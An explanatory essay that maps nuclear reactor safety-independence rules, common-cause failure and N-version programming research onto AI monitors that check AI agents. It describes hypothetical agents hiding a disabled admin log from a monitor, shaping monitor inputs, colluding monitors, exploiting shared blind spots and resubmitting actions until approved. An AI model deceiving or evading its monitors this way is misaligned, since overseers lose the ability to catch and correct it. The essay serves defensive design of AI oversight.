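# When Is an AI Monitor Independent of the Agent It Checks? Plant Safety Criteria, Collusion and Reach

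## Monitors of AI agents and what independence means

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as editing files and running programs. Some agents can also send email or spend money. Technical papers often call the model that chooses the actions the "policy". A monitor is a model, a program or a person that checks an agent's actions and can flag or block them. AI developers run monitors over their own agents, and many of those monitors are also language models. A monitor is of little use if the agent can shape what the monitor reads, or if the monitor sides with the agent. People therefore ask for *independent* monitors, but independence is hard to define.

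Engineers who protect nuclear reactors and other dangerous plants have had to define independence, because they install several safety devices for the same job and need to know whether one will still work after another has failed. Their criteria are exact, and US reactor rules have contained a version of them since 1971. But the engineers wrote them for faults, such as a pump that seizes or a cable that burns through. Unlike a fault, an agent with bad aims might look for the place where the checks are weakest.

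### Two ways an approval can be worthless

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to speed up its login page. The agent edits some files, runs the tests and reports that it has added a cache and that all tests pass. It doesn't mention that it also switched off the log of administrator logins. A second model reads the report and approves the change, which goes live.

The monitor may have been honest, because it read about a cache, which is harmless. This is input shaping, in which the agent influences what the monitor reads so that an honest monitor reaches a wrong verdict.

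In another version of the story, the monitor gets every edited line directly from the system that stores the code. It notices that the log is off but approves the change anyway, because a missing log would serve its own aims. This is collusion, which means that a monitor knowingly passes a bad action. The two models don't have to exchange any messages to collude. If the monitor is a second copy of the agent's model, their shared aims may be enough to produce collusion.

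Input shaping and collusion leave the same record, a bad change with an approval beside it, but they need different fixes. Giving the monitor evidence that the agent cannot write addresses input shaping but not collusion. Replacing the monitor with a more honest one addresses collusion, but the new monitor will still approve the cache if it reads only the report.

Nuclear security has a similar distinction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines an insider as someone with authorised access who could commit or help a malicious act, whether or not they want to. Its glossary also includes the unwitting insider, whom an adversary exploits without their knowledge. A monitor that approves something because of a false report is roughly an unwitting insider, while a colluding monitor has both access and a motive.

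Operators sort monitors by how much they can trust their reports. A trusted monitor is one that the operator has reason to think reports honestly, usually because it is too weak to pursue hidden aims. An untrusted monitor may have hidden aims, and it is often the same model as the agent.

The reasons for trusting a weak monitor are also reasons to doubt its competence. It may read all four hundred changed lines and miss that one of them disables the log, because noticing this requires understanding the whole program. A strong model would probably notice, but it is likely to be closely related to the agent, and whatever gave the agent its aims may have given the monitor the same ones. Sakharov (2026) describes the weak monitor's equivalent in plant safety in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of protection at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva.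 A barrier can be fully independent of the others and still reduce the risk too little, because it fails too often or acts too late.

### The plant vocabulary

A plant's control system runs the process from minute to minute, while its protection system shuts the process down when it becomes dangerous. For US reactors, the General Design Criteria in the online federal regulations (eCFR) require a protection system to sense accident conditions and start the safety equipment automatically.

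A channel is one complete path from measurement to decision, such as a pressure sensor with its wiring and the logic that decides whether the pressure is too high. Under the IAEA's definition, a channel produces a single output and loses its identity where that output is combined with the outputs of other channels. For an AI monitor, the channel is the monitor together with its evidence, so counting channels requires looking at the evidence as well as the models. Two models that both read a report written by the agent share the first component of their paths.

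Redundancy means having more than one channel that can do the job. Designers need it to meet the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety function to still work after any one component fails. Under the eCFR definition, several failures that result from a single occurrence count as one failure, so designers cannot dismiss them as a coincidence.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes an accident that shows why this is the right way to count. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, and the last, a low-voltage switch, held. The reactor rule counts the two mechanisms disabled by the break-up as one failure.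 Arguably all three losses are one failure, since the bomb fell because the aircraft was breaking up.

When several channels fail from one shared cause, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in its 2013 *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, gives the example of two emergency diesel generators that both fail to start because of bad fuel oil. A plugged radiator may keep one generator from starting and make the other quit while running. This is still a common-cause failure because the cause is the same, even though the symptoms differ. The NRC reserves "common-mode failure" for cases where the symptoms also match. Monitors could fail in the same way. One misleading log might lead one monitor to approve an action and another to stop without reaching a verdict, and if a missing verdict counts as approval, the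 action passes both.

A separate NRC report on common-cause failures concludes from operating experience that they contribute significantly to safety systems being unavailable. According to the report, this is unsurprising because such failures defeat the redundancy that designers built in. The eCFR text of the General Design Criteria still lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures" of redundant elements among the matters that need further development, but it requires applicants to consider them.

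The usual defence is diversity, which means doing the same safety job by different means so that one defect is less likely to defeat all of them. The IAEA gives the example of a shutdown that either a pressure limit or a temperature limit can trigger, and it also counts different working principles, manufacturers and design teams as diversity. Diversity helps, but diverse systems can still fail together. Sakharov notes that different monitoring systems at the Large Hadron Collider may all rely on the same equipment for dumping the beam. Two AI monitors from rival companies have the same problem if they send their alerts to one inbox.

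### Three meanings of independence

Under the IAEA's two-part test, equipment is independent if its ability to do its job is unaffected by the operation or failure of other equipment, and also by the effects of the event it is there to deal with. A fire alarm whose cable runs through the room most likely to burn fails the second part. The monitor of the login page fails it too, because the event it exists to catch is a bad action by the agent, and the misleading report is one of the effects of that event.

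That is a good test, but people who call two monitors independent may mean any of three things, and a pair can be independent in one sense but not in another.

The statistical meaning of independence is the easiest to measure. Two monitors are statistically independent if the probability that both miss a bad action equals the product of their separate probabilities of missing it. An operator can test this by running both monitors over a few thousand known bad actions and counting how many each one misses and how many both miss. The result may not hold for a different set of actions.

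Causal independence means that no shared cause makes both monitors miss. Sakharov lists the usual shared causes in a plant, including a common sensor, power supply, communication network, software process or maintenance procedure. A good test result does not rule these out. For example, two monitors on one server will look statistically independent in any month when the server stays up.

In the remaining sense, independence is relative to an adversary. An agent's reach is the collection of sets of channels it can make fail together, and two channels are independent relative to that reach if nothing the agent can do defeats both. This definition requires a named adversary with known powers. Sakharov comes close to this idea, arguing that independence is never a property of a component by itself and that an assessor has to judge it against the other barriers and a particular failure scenario.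 Under this definition, the scenario includes an adversary who wants the barriers to fail.

Whether two monitors share a cause of failure is a separate question from whether the agent can reach both. Two monitors on one power supply share a cause, since a power cut would stop both. They are still independent relative to the agent's reach if the agent cannot touch the supply and cannot wait for an outage and act then. Two other monitors might have no part in common, with different companies building them on different hardware, and one reading the agent's report while the other runs the software's tests. If the agent can write the report and edit the tests, it can defeat both by two separate acts. The single-failure criterion does not cover that case, because it requires the system to survive only one failure. That limit is sensible for random faults, since two unrelated breakdowns at the same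 moment are very unlikely, but an agent can cause one failure and then the other.

### Three monitors, worked through

Suppose three monitors check every action, any one of them can block it, and each misses 5% of bad actions. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a bad action is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or one in 8,000.

Now let a tenth of each monitor's misses come from a shared cause that blinds all three at once. The shared cause then accounts for 0.5% of bad actions. Sakharov gives a formula for two barriers:

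joint failure ≈ c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂

Here c is the probability that the shared cause defeats both barriers, and q₁ and q₂ are their own failure probabilities when the shared cause is absent. A third monitor adds another factor, q₃. With c = 0.005, each q has to be about 0.0452 for each monitor to still miss 5% of bad actions overall. The probability that all three miss the same bad action is then 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0452³, which is about 0.51%, or one bad action in about 200. That is some 40 times higher than if the monitors were independent, and an operator who tested them one at a time would see no difference.

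The same sum for other numbers of monitors gives:

| Monitors | Joint miss, all misses independent | Joint miss, a tenth of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.70% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.51% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 0.50% |

A second monitor is well worth adding even with the shared cause. A fourth is nearly useless, because the shared cause keeps the joint miss rate at or above 0.5% no matter how many monitors there are. With three monitors, halving the shared cause would lower the joint miss rate to about 0.26%.

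The share of bad actions that get through also depends on the voting rule. Some protection systems act only when two or more channels agree, which the IAEA calls coincidence. This reduces needless shutdowns, which are expensive and, as Sakharov observes, can hide the real faults when there are too many. False alarms from AI monitors create a similar reason to require agreement. But if two of the three monitors must object before an action is blocked, about 0.73% of bad actions get through even when every miss is independent.

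In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, and 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. The paper covers techniques for training and designing safe models, not monitoring, but the same arithmetic applies to monitors. Dung and Mai compared seven such techniques against seven general failure modes and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them.

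All these figures are averages over some collection of bad actions, and they hold only if the actions occur independently of what the monitors miss. That is a fair assumption for faults. But if an agent knows which actions all three monitors miss, and one of them serves its purpose, it will pick that one and face no effective check, whether the jointly missed actions are 0.51% of the collection or 0.0125%. An agent with only a rough idea of the blind spots will evade the monitors more often than the averages suggest, but not every time. How much the agent knows and how much it can reach may therefore matter more than miss rates measured on test cases, which reflect neither.

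People have relied on one channel to check another in cases involving reactors, safety-critical software, sabotaged plants, AI developers and auditors. In each case, which channels could a single party have made fail together, and would the criteria in use have revealed this beforehand?

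## How reactor rules separate protection from control

A reactor's control system can cause the accident that its protection system has to stop. For example, if the controller gets a false pressure reading, it may heat the water when it should be cooling it. US rules therefore limit what the two systems may share and set how much protection must remain when a shared part fails. An AI agent roughly corresponds to the control system, because it does the work and can do the damage, and its monitor corresponds to the protection system. Most of the reactor rules have fairly direct counterparts for agents and monitors, though some are much harder to satisfy for AI than for reactors.

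### General Design Criteria 21 to 24

General Design Criteria 21 to 24 cover the reliability and independence of protection systems. Criterion 21 contains the single-failure criterion and also requires enough redundancy that operators can normally take one channel out of service without losing the required minimum redundancy. According to NRC's *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2022), a draft guide on digital safety equipment, operators must also be able to test channels independently while the reactor runs. Without such tests, they might not notice a failed channel, because the plant runs normally without it.

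The same can happen with monitors. Suppose either of two monitors can block an action. The operator should sometimes submit a known bad action and record each monitor's verdict separately. If the operator records only whether the action got through, one monitor could be broken for months without anyone noticing, because the other still blocks the bad actions.

Criterion 22 requires that natural events, normal operation, maintenance, testing and accidents not disable the protection function by affecting several channels at once. Designers must use diversity as far as is practical to prevent this. For a monitor, the accident conditions include a misleading report like the one about the login page. Maintenance is easier to overlook. If an engineer rewrites the instructions of all three monitors at the same time, one badly worded sentence can disable all three. Changing one monitor and testing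 it before changing the next would be safer.

Criterion 23 requires a protection system that loses power or overheats to fail into a safe state, or into another state the designer has shown to be acceptable. Many reactors hold their control rods up with electromagnets, so a power cut drops the rods and stops the chain reaction. The equivalent for an AI monitor is to block the agent's action if the monitor crashes or loses its evidence. But stopping an agent isn't always safe. Stopping one halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new server may leave both copies unusable. The operator would have to work out an acceptable stopping point for each kind of task in advance, and some tasks may not have a good one.

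Criterion 24 allows protection and control systems to share components, provided that if a shared component fails, what remains still meets all the requirements for a protection system. An operator can apply this to monitors by excluding every monitor that depends on something the agent also uses, such as a test suite, and checking whether the rest would be enough on their own, though often there will be none left.

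### The IEEE standard

The criteria are short, so the details are left to standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which the NRC makes binding by citing them in its regulations. IEEE 603 largely overlaps with the IAEA's two-part test, but it lists three things that safety equipment must be independent of: redundant parts of the same safety system, the effects of the accident, and other systems in the plant. For AI monitors, this would mean that one monitor's failure doesn't disable another, that a bad action doesn't corrupt the evidence of that action, and that the agent's ordinary work can't interfere with the monitors.

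NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) summarises IEEE 279, a 1971 standard that defines the protection system as everything from the sensors to the input terminals of the actuation devices. The independence requirements therefore cover the sensors too. By the same reasoning, the program that collects an agent's logs is part of the monitor, so an operator who lets the agent configure that program has let it configure part of the monitor.

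Another reactor rule draws the boundary differently, at the sensor's output. In February 1983, at the Salem plant in New Jersey, both of a reactor's trip breakers failed to open on an automatic signal, and the operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. The next year the NRC adopted a rule requiring backup equipment for such cases. NRC's *Acceptance Criteria and Guidelines for Instrumentation and Control Systems Important to Safety* (1997) quotes the rule as requiring this equipment to be diverse from the normal trip system and independent of it "from sensor output to the final actuation device". The backup may therefore use the same sensors, which is reasonable if the concern is a stuck breaker. Two monitors that run different models but read the same log would meet an equivalent requirement, but they would not help against an agent that can write to the log.

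Since 1999, new applicants have had to follow the 1991 edition of IEEE 603, while older plants may follow IEEE 279 or, in some cases, the terms of their own licences. In December 2025 the NRC proposed to adopt the 2018 edition, so the requirement for new applicants may have just changed. The 2018 edition has a new clause on common-cause failure, but only its first sentence would be binding. That sentence requires designers to address common-cause failures that could degrade or defeat the safety function. The methods that follow it would count as guidance.

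NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) gave 26 October 2026 as the publication date for the final rule. In September the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which tracks these rules, still listed it as pending, with a date of 30 October. Publication on either date is unconfirmed. If the NRC kept to its schedule, the rule took effect at the end of November, after the 30-day delay set in the proposal. Otherwise the 1991 edition still applies. The NRC also has a much larger revision under way. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Power Magazine) describes a 553-page proposal from July 2026 that covers many parts of the licensing regulations, including the one that contains the General Design Criteria.

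### A sensor shared by control and protection

A pressure sensor shared between protection and control best shows why Criterion 24 exists. Suppose a reactor has three pressure channels, A, B and C, and shuts down when any two of them read above 165 bar. Normal pressure is 155 bar. To save money, the designer also connects channel A's sensor to the pressure controller, which runs heaters to raise the pressure and a cool spray to lower it. This example leaves out the relief valves and other shutdown triggers that real reactors have.

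If the sensor in channel A fails and reads 140 bar while the true pressure is still 155, the controller responds correctly to the false reading by turning the heaters on and the spray off. The true pressure climbs past 165 bar, but channel A still reads 140 and doesn't vote for a shutdown. The same fault has raised the pressure and disabled one of the channels that should detect the rise.

If nothing else is wrong, B and C both vote and the reactor shuts down. Now add one further failure. Channel B has been stuck at 155 bar since last week, and nobody has noticed. Only C votes, and the trip fails. With a fourth channel, D, there are two votes and the trip works:

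| Channel | Condition | Reading at a true 166 bar | Votes for shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | failed low, also feeds the controller | 140 | no |
| B | stuck | 155 | no |
| C | healthy | 166 | yes |
| D (only in the four-channel design) | healthy | 166 | yes |

The second failure counts because the single-failure criterion requires a protection system to survive one failure on top of the accident, and here the failure of sensor A is the accident. IEEE 279 had a rule for this situation in 1971, and IEEE 603 kept it: if one random failure can both cause a dangerous control action and disable a protection channel, the other channels must still work after a second random failure.

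Some arithmetic shows how much the shared sensor costs. Let each channel be out of order 1% of the time, independently of the others. When the pressure rises for some unrelated reason, a two-out-of-three trip fails only if at least two channels are out of order:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

If three channels are each out of order 1% of the time, independently, and the trip needs two of them, it fails about one time in 3,400. When the pressure rises because sensor A, which control and protection share, has failed, channel A cannot detect the rise. The trip then fails if either B or C is out of order, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99², or about one in 50. The trip is therefore nearly 70 times more likely to fail in the accident that the shared sensor causes. Adding a fourth channel brings the figure back to one in 3,400, because the trip then fails only if at least two of the three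 channels other than A are out of order.

In general, if a shutdown takes *k* votes, the designer needs at least *k* + 2 channels. This must hold during maintenance too, because taking channel D out for testing turns the four-channel design back into the three-channel one. Under IEEE 603, operators can deal with this by reducing the number of votes required, disconnecting the controller from the shared channel, or setting the channel under test to count as a vote for shutdown.

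Designers can also stop the false reading from changing the pressure. They can give the controller its own sensor, or have it use the median of several channels, so that one low reading has little effect. The IEEE standards require isolation devices wherever a protection signal goes to the control system. These devices prevent a short circuit in the controller from damaging the protection channel, but they let a false reading through because it is electrically normal.

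The counterpart for a coding agent could be a test suite. The agent runs the tests to decide whether its work is finished, and one of its monitors uses the same results to decide whether the change is safe. Suppose a broken access-control test always passes. The agent introduces a bug that lets any customer read any other customer's invoices, and submits the change because the tests pass. The monitor approves it for the same reason. As with sensor A, one fault both lets the danger arise and keeps a monitor from detecting it, even if the agent has no bad aims.

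An operator could copy the reactor solution and require enough monitors to block an action even after the shared fault and one more failure. If the agent's work can blind *r* of *n* monitors at once, and blocking takes *k* objections, then *n* − *r* − 1 must be at least *k*. For example, if any one of three monitors can block an action but the agent's work can blind two of them, an accidental failure of the third leaves none to block it. The main difficulty with a hostile agent is determining *r*.

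### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were using a candle to find air leaks where cables passed through a wall, since a draught would move the flame. The flame ignited the foam that sealed the opening, and the fire spread along the cables into a reactor building. It burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, hundreds of which belonged to safety systems. One reactor lost its emergency core cooling systems despite the redundancy in its design, and the operators kept its core covered by using pumps designed for other purposes.

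The designers had kept the redundant circuits electrically separate so that a short circuit in one would not disable another. This made the circuits independent, but only with respect to electrical faults. The fire spread through foam and cable insulation, and the redundant cables ran close enough together to burn in the same fire.

The NRC responded with a set of fire protection rules, Appendix R, which it issued in 1980 for plants that had started operating before 1979. Where redundant cables or equipment for shutting down the reactor are in the same fire area, the plant generally has to protect them in one of these ways:

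- a fire barrier between them that lasts three hours
- more than 20 feet (about 6 metres) of horizontal distance, with nothing combustible in between, plus fire detectors and automatic sprinklers or similar equipment
- a one-hour fire barrier around one of the two sets, again with detectors and automatic suppression

If none of these is feasible, the plant needs another way of shutting down that doesn't depend on the area at all.

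These distances and times apply only to fire. Twenty feet of clear floor won't protect equipment from a flood that fills the room, and a three-hour wall won't help if two pumps have the same manufacturing defect. Systems are independent only with respect to a particular cause of failure, so a plant that has dealt with one cause may still be exposed to another. Likewise, a training mistake at one company may not affect a monitor from another company, but an agent that administers the account both monitors run under could affect both.

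Appendix R also suggests a way to check an agent's monitors. An engineer takes one fire area at a time, assumes that a fire there damages whatever lacks the required protection, and asks whether the reactor can still shut down. For an agent, the counterpart of a fire area is everything that one password or one machine gives it access to. The operator assumes that the agent has altered all of it and asks whether at least one monitor could still get true evidence and block the action. This assumption may be pessimistic for a well-behaved agent, but the fire analysis also assumes an event that is unlikely on any given day.

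The one-hour barrier is enough only because detectors and sprinklers can control the fire before the barrier gives way. Similarly, a restriction that an agent could eventually get around may still be useful if something detects the attempt and somebody responds in time. Without detection, the restriction has to hold on its own, like the three-hour wall, and it is hard to know how long any restriction would hold against an agent that can keep trying.

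Another reactor rule goes beyond distance and requires disconnection. Under the definitions in eCFR, a nuclear plant's alternate power source must be connectable to the emergency power systems but "not normally connected" to them. While it is disconnected, a fault in the normal supply can't spread to it. The operator of an AI agent could likewise keep a reserve monitor on a machine that the agent has no connection to, and use it to review a sample of past actions, but this monitor couldn't block actions as they happen.

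### Data between safety and non-safety equipment

A fire can break a circuit, or it can make two wires touch and produce a false signal that nobody sent. Appendix R covers both. NRC's *Design Practices for Communications and Workstations in Highly Integrated Control Rooms*, a 2009 report by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, makes the same distinction for digital messages. In a communication failure, a message gets lost in transmission, whereas in an information failure it arrives and appears valid but is wrong.

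Lost messages are easier to detect than wrong ones. The sender can number its messages so that the receiver notices a gap, and the receiver can treat silence as a fault. A checksum, a short number calculated from the message, also reveals most accidental damage in transit. These checks can't detect a message that was already wrong when it was sent. In the pressure example, sensor A's reading of 140 bar could arrive on time with a perfect checksum. To find the error, somebody has to compare it with another measurement, such as the readings near 155 bar from the healthy channels.

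For a monitor, a communication failure is a missing log entry, and an information failure is an entry saying that the agent ran the tests when it didn't. The operator can handle missing entries by numbering every entry and blocking the agent when a number is skipped. To catch false entries, the monitor needs a second source that the agent doesn't write, such as the test server's record. Signing the log helps only if something other than the agent signs it, because the agent's signature would just prove that the agent wrote the entry.

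A faulty component can also send different values to different receivers. Computer scientists call the problem of reaching agreement despite such faults the Byzantine generals problem, and the Oak Ridge report has an appendix on it. In the classic version, with unsigned messages, the healthy participants are guaranteed to agree only if they make up more than two thirds of the total, so tolerating one faulty participant takes at least four in all. An agent could similarly describe its plan differently to two monitors. Making both monitors read the same record would prevent this, but the record would then be a shared component, and a false entry in it would mislead both.

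Reactor guidance also limits what non-safety equipment may send to safety equipment. The NRC draft on digital devices calls for enough independence that faults don't spread from non-safety systems to safety systems or between redundant parts of a safety system. It also calls for data links with enough capacity to prevent congestion. An AI monitor needs spare capacity for the same reason. If it can read 2,000 changed lines an hour and the agent produces 10,000, four fifths of the lines either wait or go through unread. The safe choice is to make them wait, but an operator paying for a fast agent may not want to.

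The NRC's *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), the draft guide accompanying the proposed rule, adds that the path from sensor data to safety action must not depend on other channels or outside systems. It also mentions hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. A plant can use it to send readings from the protection system to the office network, with no electronic path back.

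An AI monitor can't have that kind of isolation. A pressure sensor measures the water directly, so a protection channel doesn't need any information from the controller. A monitor has to read the agent's output, because that is what it judges. Even if it reads the code instead of the agent's summary, the agent wrote that code, including the comments and function names. One-way hardware could prevent the agent from changing the monitor's files or settings, but the agent's text would still have to pass through it to the monitor.

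The text is a problem under another rule in the NRC draft, which says that equipment in one part of a safety system should be unable to send software instructions to a safety processor in another part, unless the safety functions on that processor are bypassed or out of service. A conventional processor can meet this rule because its program is separate from the pressure readings it handles, so a reading of 140 can't change the program. A language model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text, and it may follow an instruction that it finds in the evidence. Operators can mark which text is which and train the model to respect the marking, but the separation then depends on how the model tends to behave. An engineer couldn't verify it by inspecting the wiring, so the monitor would meet the rule only approximately.

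The data rules are all about faults, and the NRC draft leaves malicious attacks to separate cybersecurity regulations.

### Watchdog timers and tests of the monitor

A watchdog timer checks whether a processor is still running. The processor has to reset the timer at regular intervals. If the processor locks up, the timer runs out and puts the system's outputs into a safe state chosen in advance. According to the NRC draft, the timer should be independent of the processor it monitors, so that the same failure doesn't stop both. If the timer were a program on the same processor, it would freeze too. The draft accepts a separate hardware timer as one solution. The NRC issued the final guide in July 2023.

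An operator could build the same protection for a monitor, with a timer that suspends the agent's permissions if the monitor gives no verdict within 30 seconds. The timer shouldn't share a server or an account with the monitor, and the agent shouldn't be able to reset it. The timer is cheap to build, and it follows one of the few reactor rules that carry over to AI almost unchanged.

A watchdog timer detects only that a processor has stopped. A processor that runs the wrong calculation on schedule will still reset the timer, and so will a monitor that approves everything. To detect such a monitor, the operator has to test it with actions whose correct verdict is known.

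Such tests are less informative for a language model than for plant equipment. The NRC drafts of 2022 and 2025 both call for safety systems to be predictable and repeatable, meaning that the same inputs under the same conditions always produce the same output. A channel that trips at 165 bar in a test will trip at 165 bar the next day unless something breaks. A language model may give different verdicts on the same action because its answers usually involve some random choice. If a monitor has a 5% chance of approving a certain bad action on each attempt, and the agent may resubmit after a rejection, the chance of at least one approval in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An operator can avoid this by making the first rejection final or by sending repeated attempts to a person. Making the random choices the same each time would help with exact repeats, but the agent could change one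 line and try again.

Testing can also weaken a safety system. The NRC draft requires that when self-testing software doesn't meet the same safety standard as the system it tests, no failure of the test can inhibit the safety function. Tests of an AI monitor can easily break this rule. An operator who submits fake bad actions may label them so that the alarm system ignores them. If the agent can add that label to its own actions, it can keep them from raising an alarm. It's safer to let the test actions raise alarms, keep the list of them where the agent can't read or change it, and remove the false alarms from the records afterwards.

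## Programs and language models that fail on the same cases

The reactor rules deal mostly with things that two channels share, such as a sensor or a room. Two monitors that share nothing of that kind may still miss the same bad action because it is hard for anyone to recognise. Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make software reliable by having several people write the same program separately.

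In N-version programming, N teams write programs from one specification without talking to each other. A computer runs all N programs on the same input, and a voter takes the majority answer. Running identical copies of a program gives little protection against its mistakes because every copy contains them, but people who work apart might make different ones. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps. Swedish State Railways used two for signals around Gothenburg, and turned the lights red if the programs disagreed. Some advocates argued that the versions wouldn't need much testing, and someone suggested buying them by mail order from hobbyists. These uses and proposals all relied on separately written programs failing independently.

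Writing a program several times was expensive, which limited the use of N-version programming. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people are experimenting with it again because language models write programs cheaply.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To enter the experiment, each version had to pass a different set of 200 test cases, because a shared set might have filtered the same mistakes out of every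 version.

Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They counted a program as failing on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the 28th program's.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

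Some coincidences would happen by chance. If the programs fail independently and program *i* has failure probability pᵢ, the probability that none fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

The probability P₁ that exactly one program fails is a sum of 27 terms, one for each program failing while the other 26 succeed. The probability that two or more fail is then 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the failure rates from the experiment, the expected number of such inputs is about 126 in a million. The real count was ten times as high, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction (z = 100.51). A z of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

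Some pairs of programs were much worse than that. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all 323 of them too. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the two programs had failed independently, they would have shared about 0.3 failures on average.

Some of the shared failures came from the same mistake. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot about 180. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times. The counts differed because the rest of the code did, but whenever the second program failed, the first did too.

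Different mistakes could also make programs fail on the same inputs. Many of the faults behind the shared failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. Two monitors could therefore miss the same actions even if an engineer compares their designs and finds no common flaw.

### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who developed and promoted N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment for years. They said that the programs were casual classroom work, that 200 test cases were too few, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, a lower rate than any the UCLA group had published.

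The critics also cited a UCLA study of six programs, in which the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. But programs that fail on the same input defeat a vote even if their faults differ. Knight and Leveson noted that the published UCLA papers contained no test of whether the failures were independent.

*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* then repeated the analysis on 20 other programs from four universities. A larger team, led by David Eckhardt of NASA and including John Kelly, one of the critics, ran the programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that they fail independently.

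The critics were right that the experiment was small. The programs were only a few hundred lines long, and Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other applications. They also didn't conclude that extra versions are useless. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that two-out-of-three votes among the 27 programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some trios were less reliable than some single programs. An operator who adds a monitor will probably gain some reliability too, but can't calculate how much from the separate miss rates.

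The alternative is to measure joint failures, but when these are rare, measuring them takes many tests. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 requires about 4,600 tests without a failure, and that a rate below one in 10,000 requires ten times as many. In the earlier example, three independent monitors would all miss the same bad action one time in 8,000. By the same formula, confirming that rate takes about 37,000 bad actions with no joint miss. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify the independence assumption for the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

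### How difficult inputs cause joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that, under very general conditions, programmers who never influence each other will still, on average, write programs that fail together.

The difficulty of an input x can be measured by t(x), the proportion of all the programs people might have written for the job that fail on x. Two of these programs picked at random fail independently on that one input, so both fail with probability t(x)².

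In use, the programs get many different inputs. A single program's failure rate is the average of t(x) over those inputs, E[t], and independence would make the joint failure rate (E[t])². But the actual joint failure rate is the average of t(x)², or E[t²]. By definition the variance of t is Var(t) = E[t²] − (E[t])², so

E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t)

A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if all inputs that occur are equally difficult, which hardly ever happens. Joint failures are therefore more common than they would be if the programs failed independently, and the excess depends on how much the difficulty varies. Making every program more reliable doesn't make their failures independent if the remaining failures are all on a few hard inputs.

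The same holds for monitors. Suppose a tenth of bad actions are hard, so that half of the monitors an operator might build would miss them, and every monitor catches the rest. Then t = 0.5 for a tenth of the actions and 0 for the others. Each monitor misses 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of bad actions on average. If two monitors failed independently, both would miss 0.05² = 0.25% of bad actions. The correct figure is 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5%, ten times as high, because any action that one monitor misses must be hard, and the other monitor then has a 50% chance of missing it instead of 5%.

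An agent with bad aims that knows which kind is hard will use only that kind, and both monitors will then miss with probability 0.5² = 25%. That is 100 times what independence predicts, although the monitors are exactly as good as before. The same calculation for other numbers of monitors gives:

| Monitors | Independence prediction | Actions arrive at random | Agent picks only the hard kind |
|---|---|---|---|
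| 1 | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.5% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.25% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 0.63% | 6.3% |

Each extra monitor halves the joint miss rate, even against the agent. The shared cause that made every monitor fail in the earlier example corresponds to a group of actions with t = 1, which no number of monitors will catch.

The 25% is an average over all the monitors the operator might have built. An agent that knows the blind spots of the actual pair could do better or worse. Eckhardt and Lee note that two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs, and if two monitors did so, the agent could find no input on which both fail.

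Majority voting can also make failures more likely. If more than half of the possible programs fail on some input, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely on that input. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the overall failure rate is lowest with seven versions and rises slightly after that. Even where adding versions keeps helping, it may help much less than it would if the programs failed independently. In another example, each program fails on 0.02% of inputs, and getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions, compared with five if failures were independent. Letting any single monitor block an action avoids wrong majorities.

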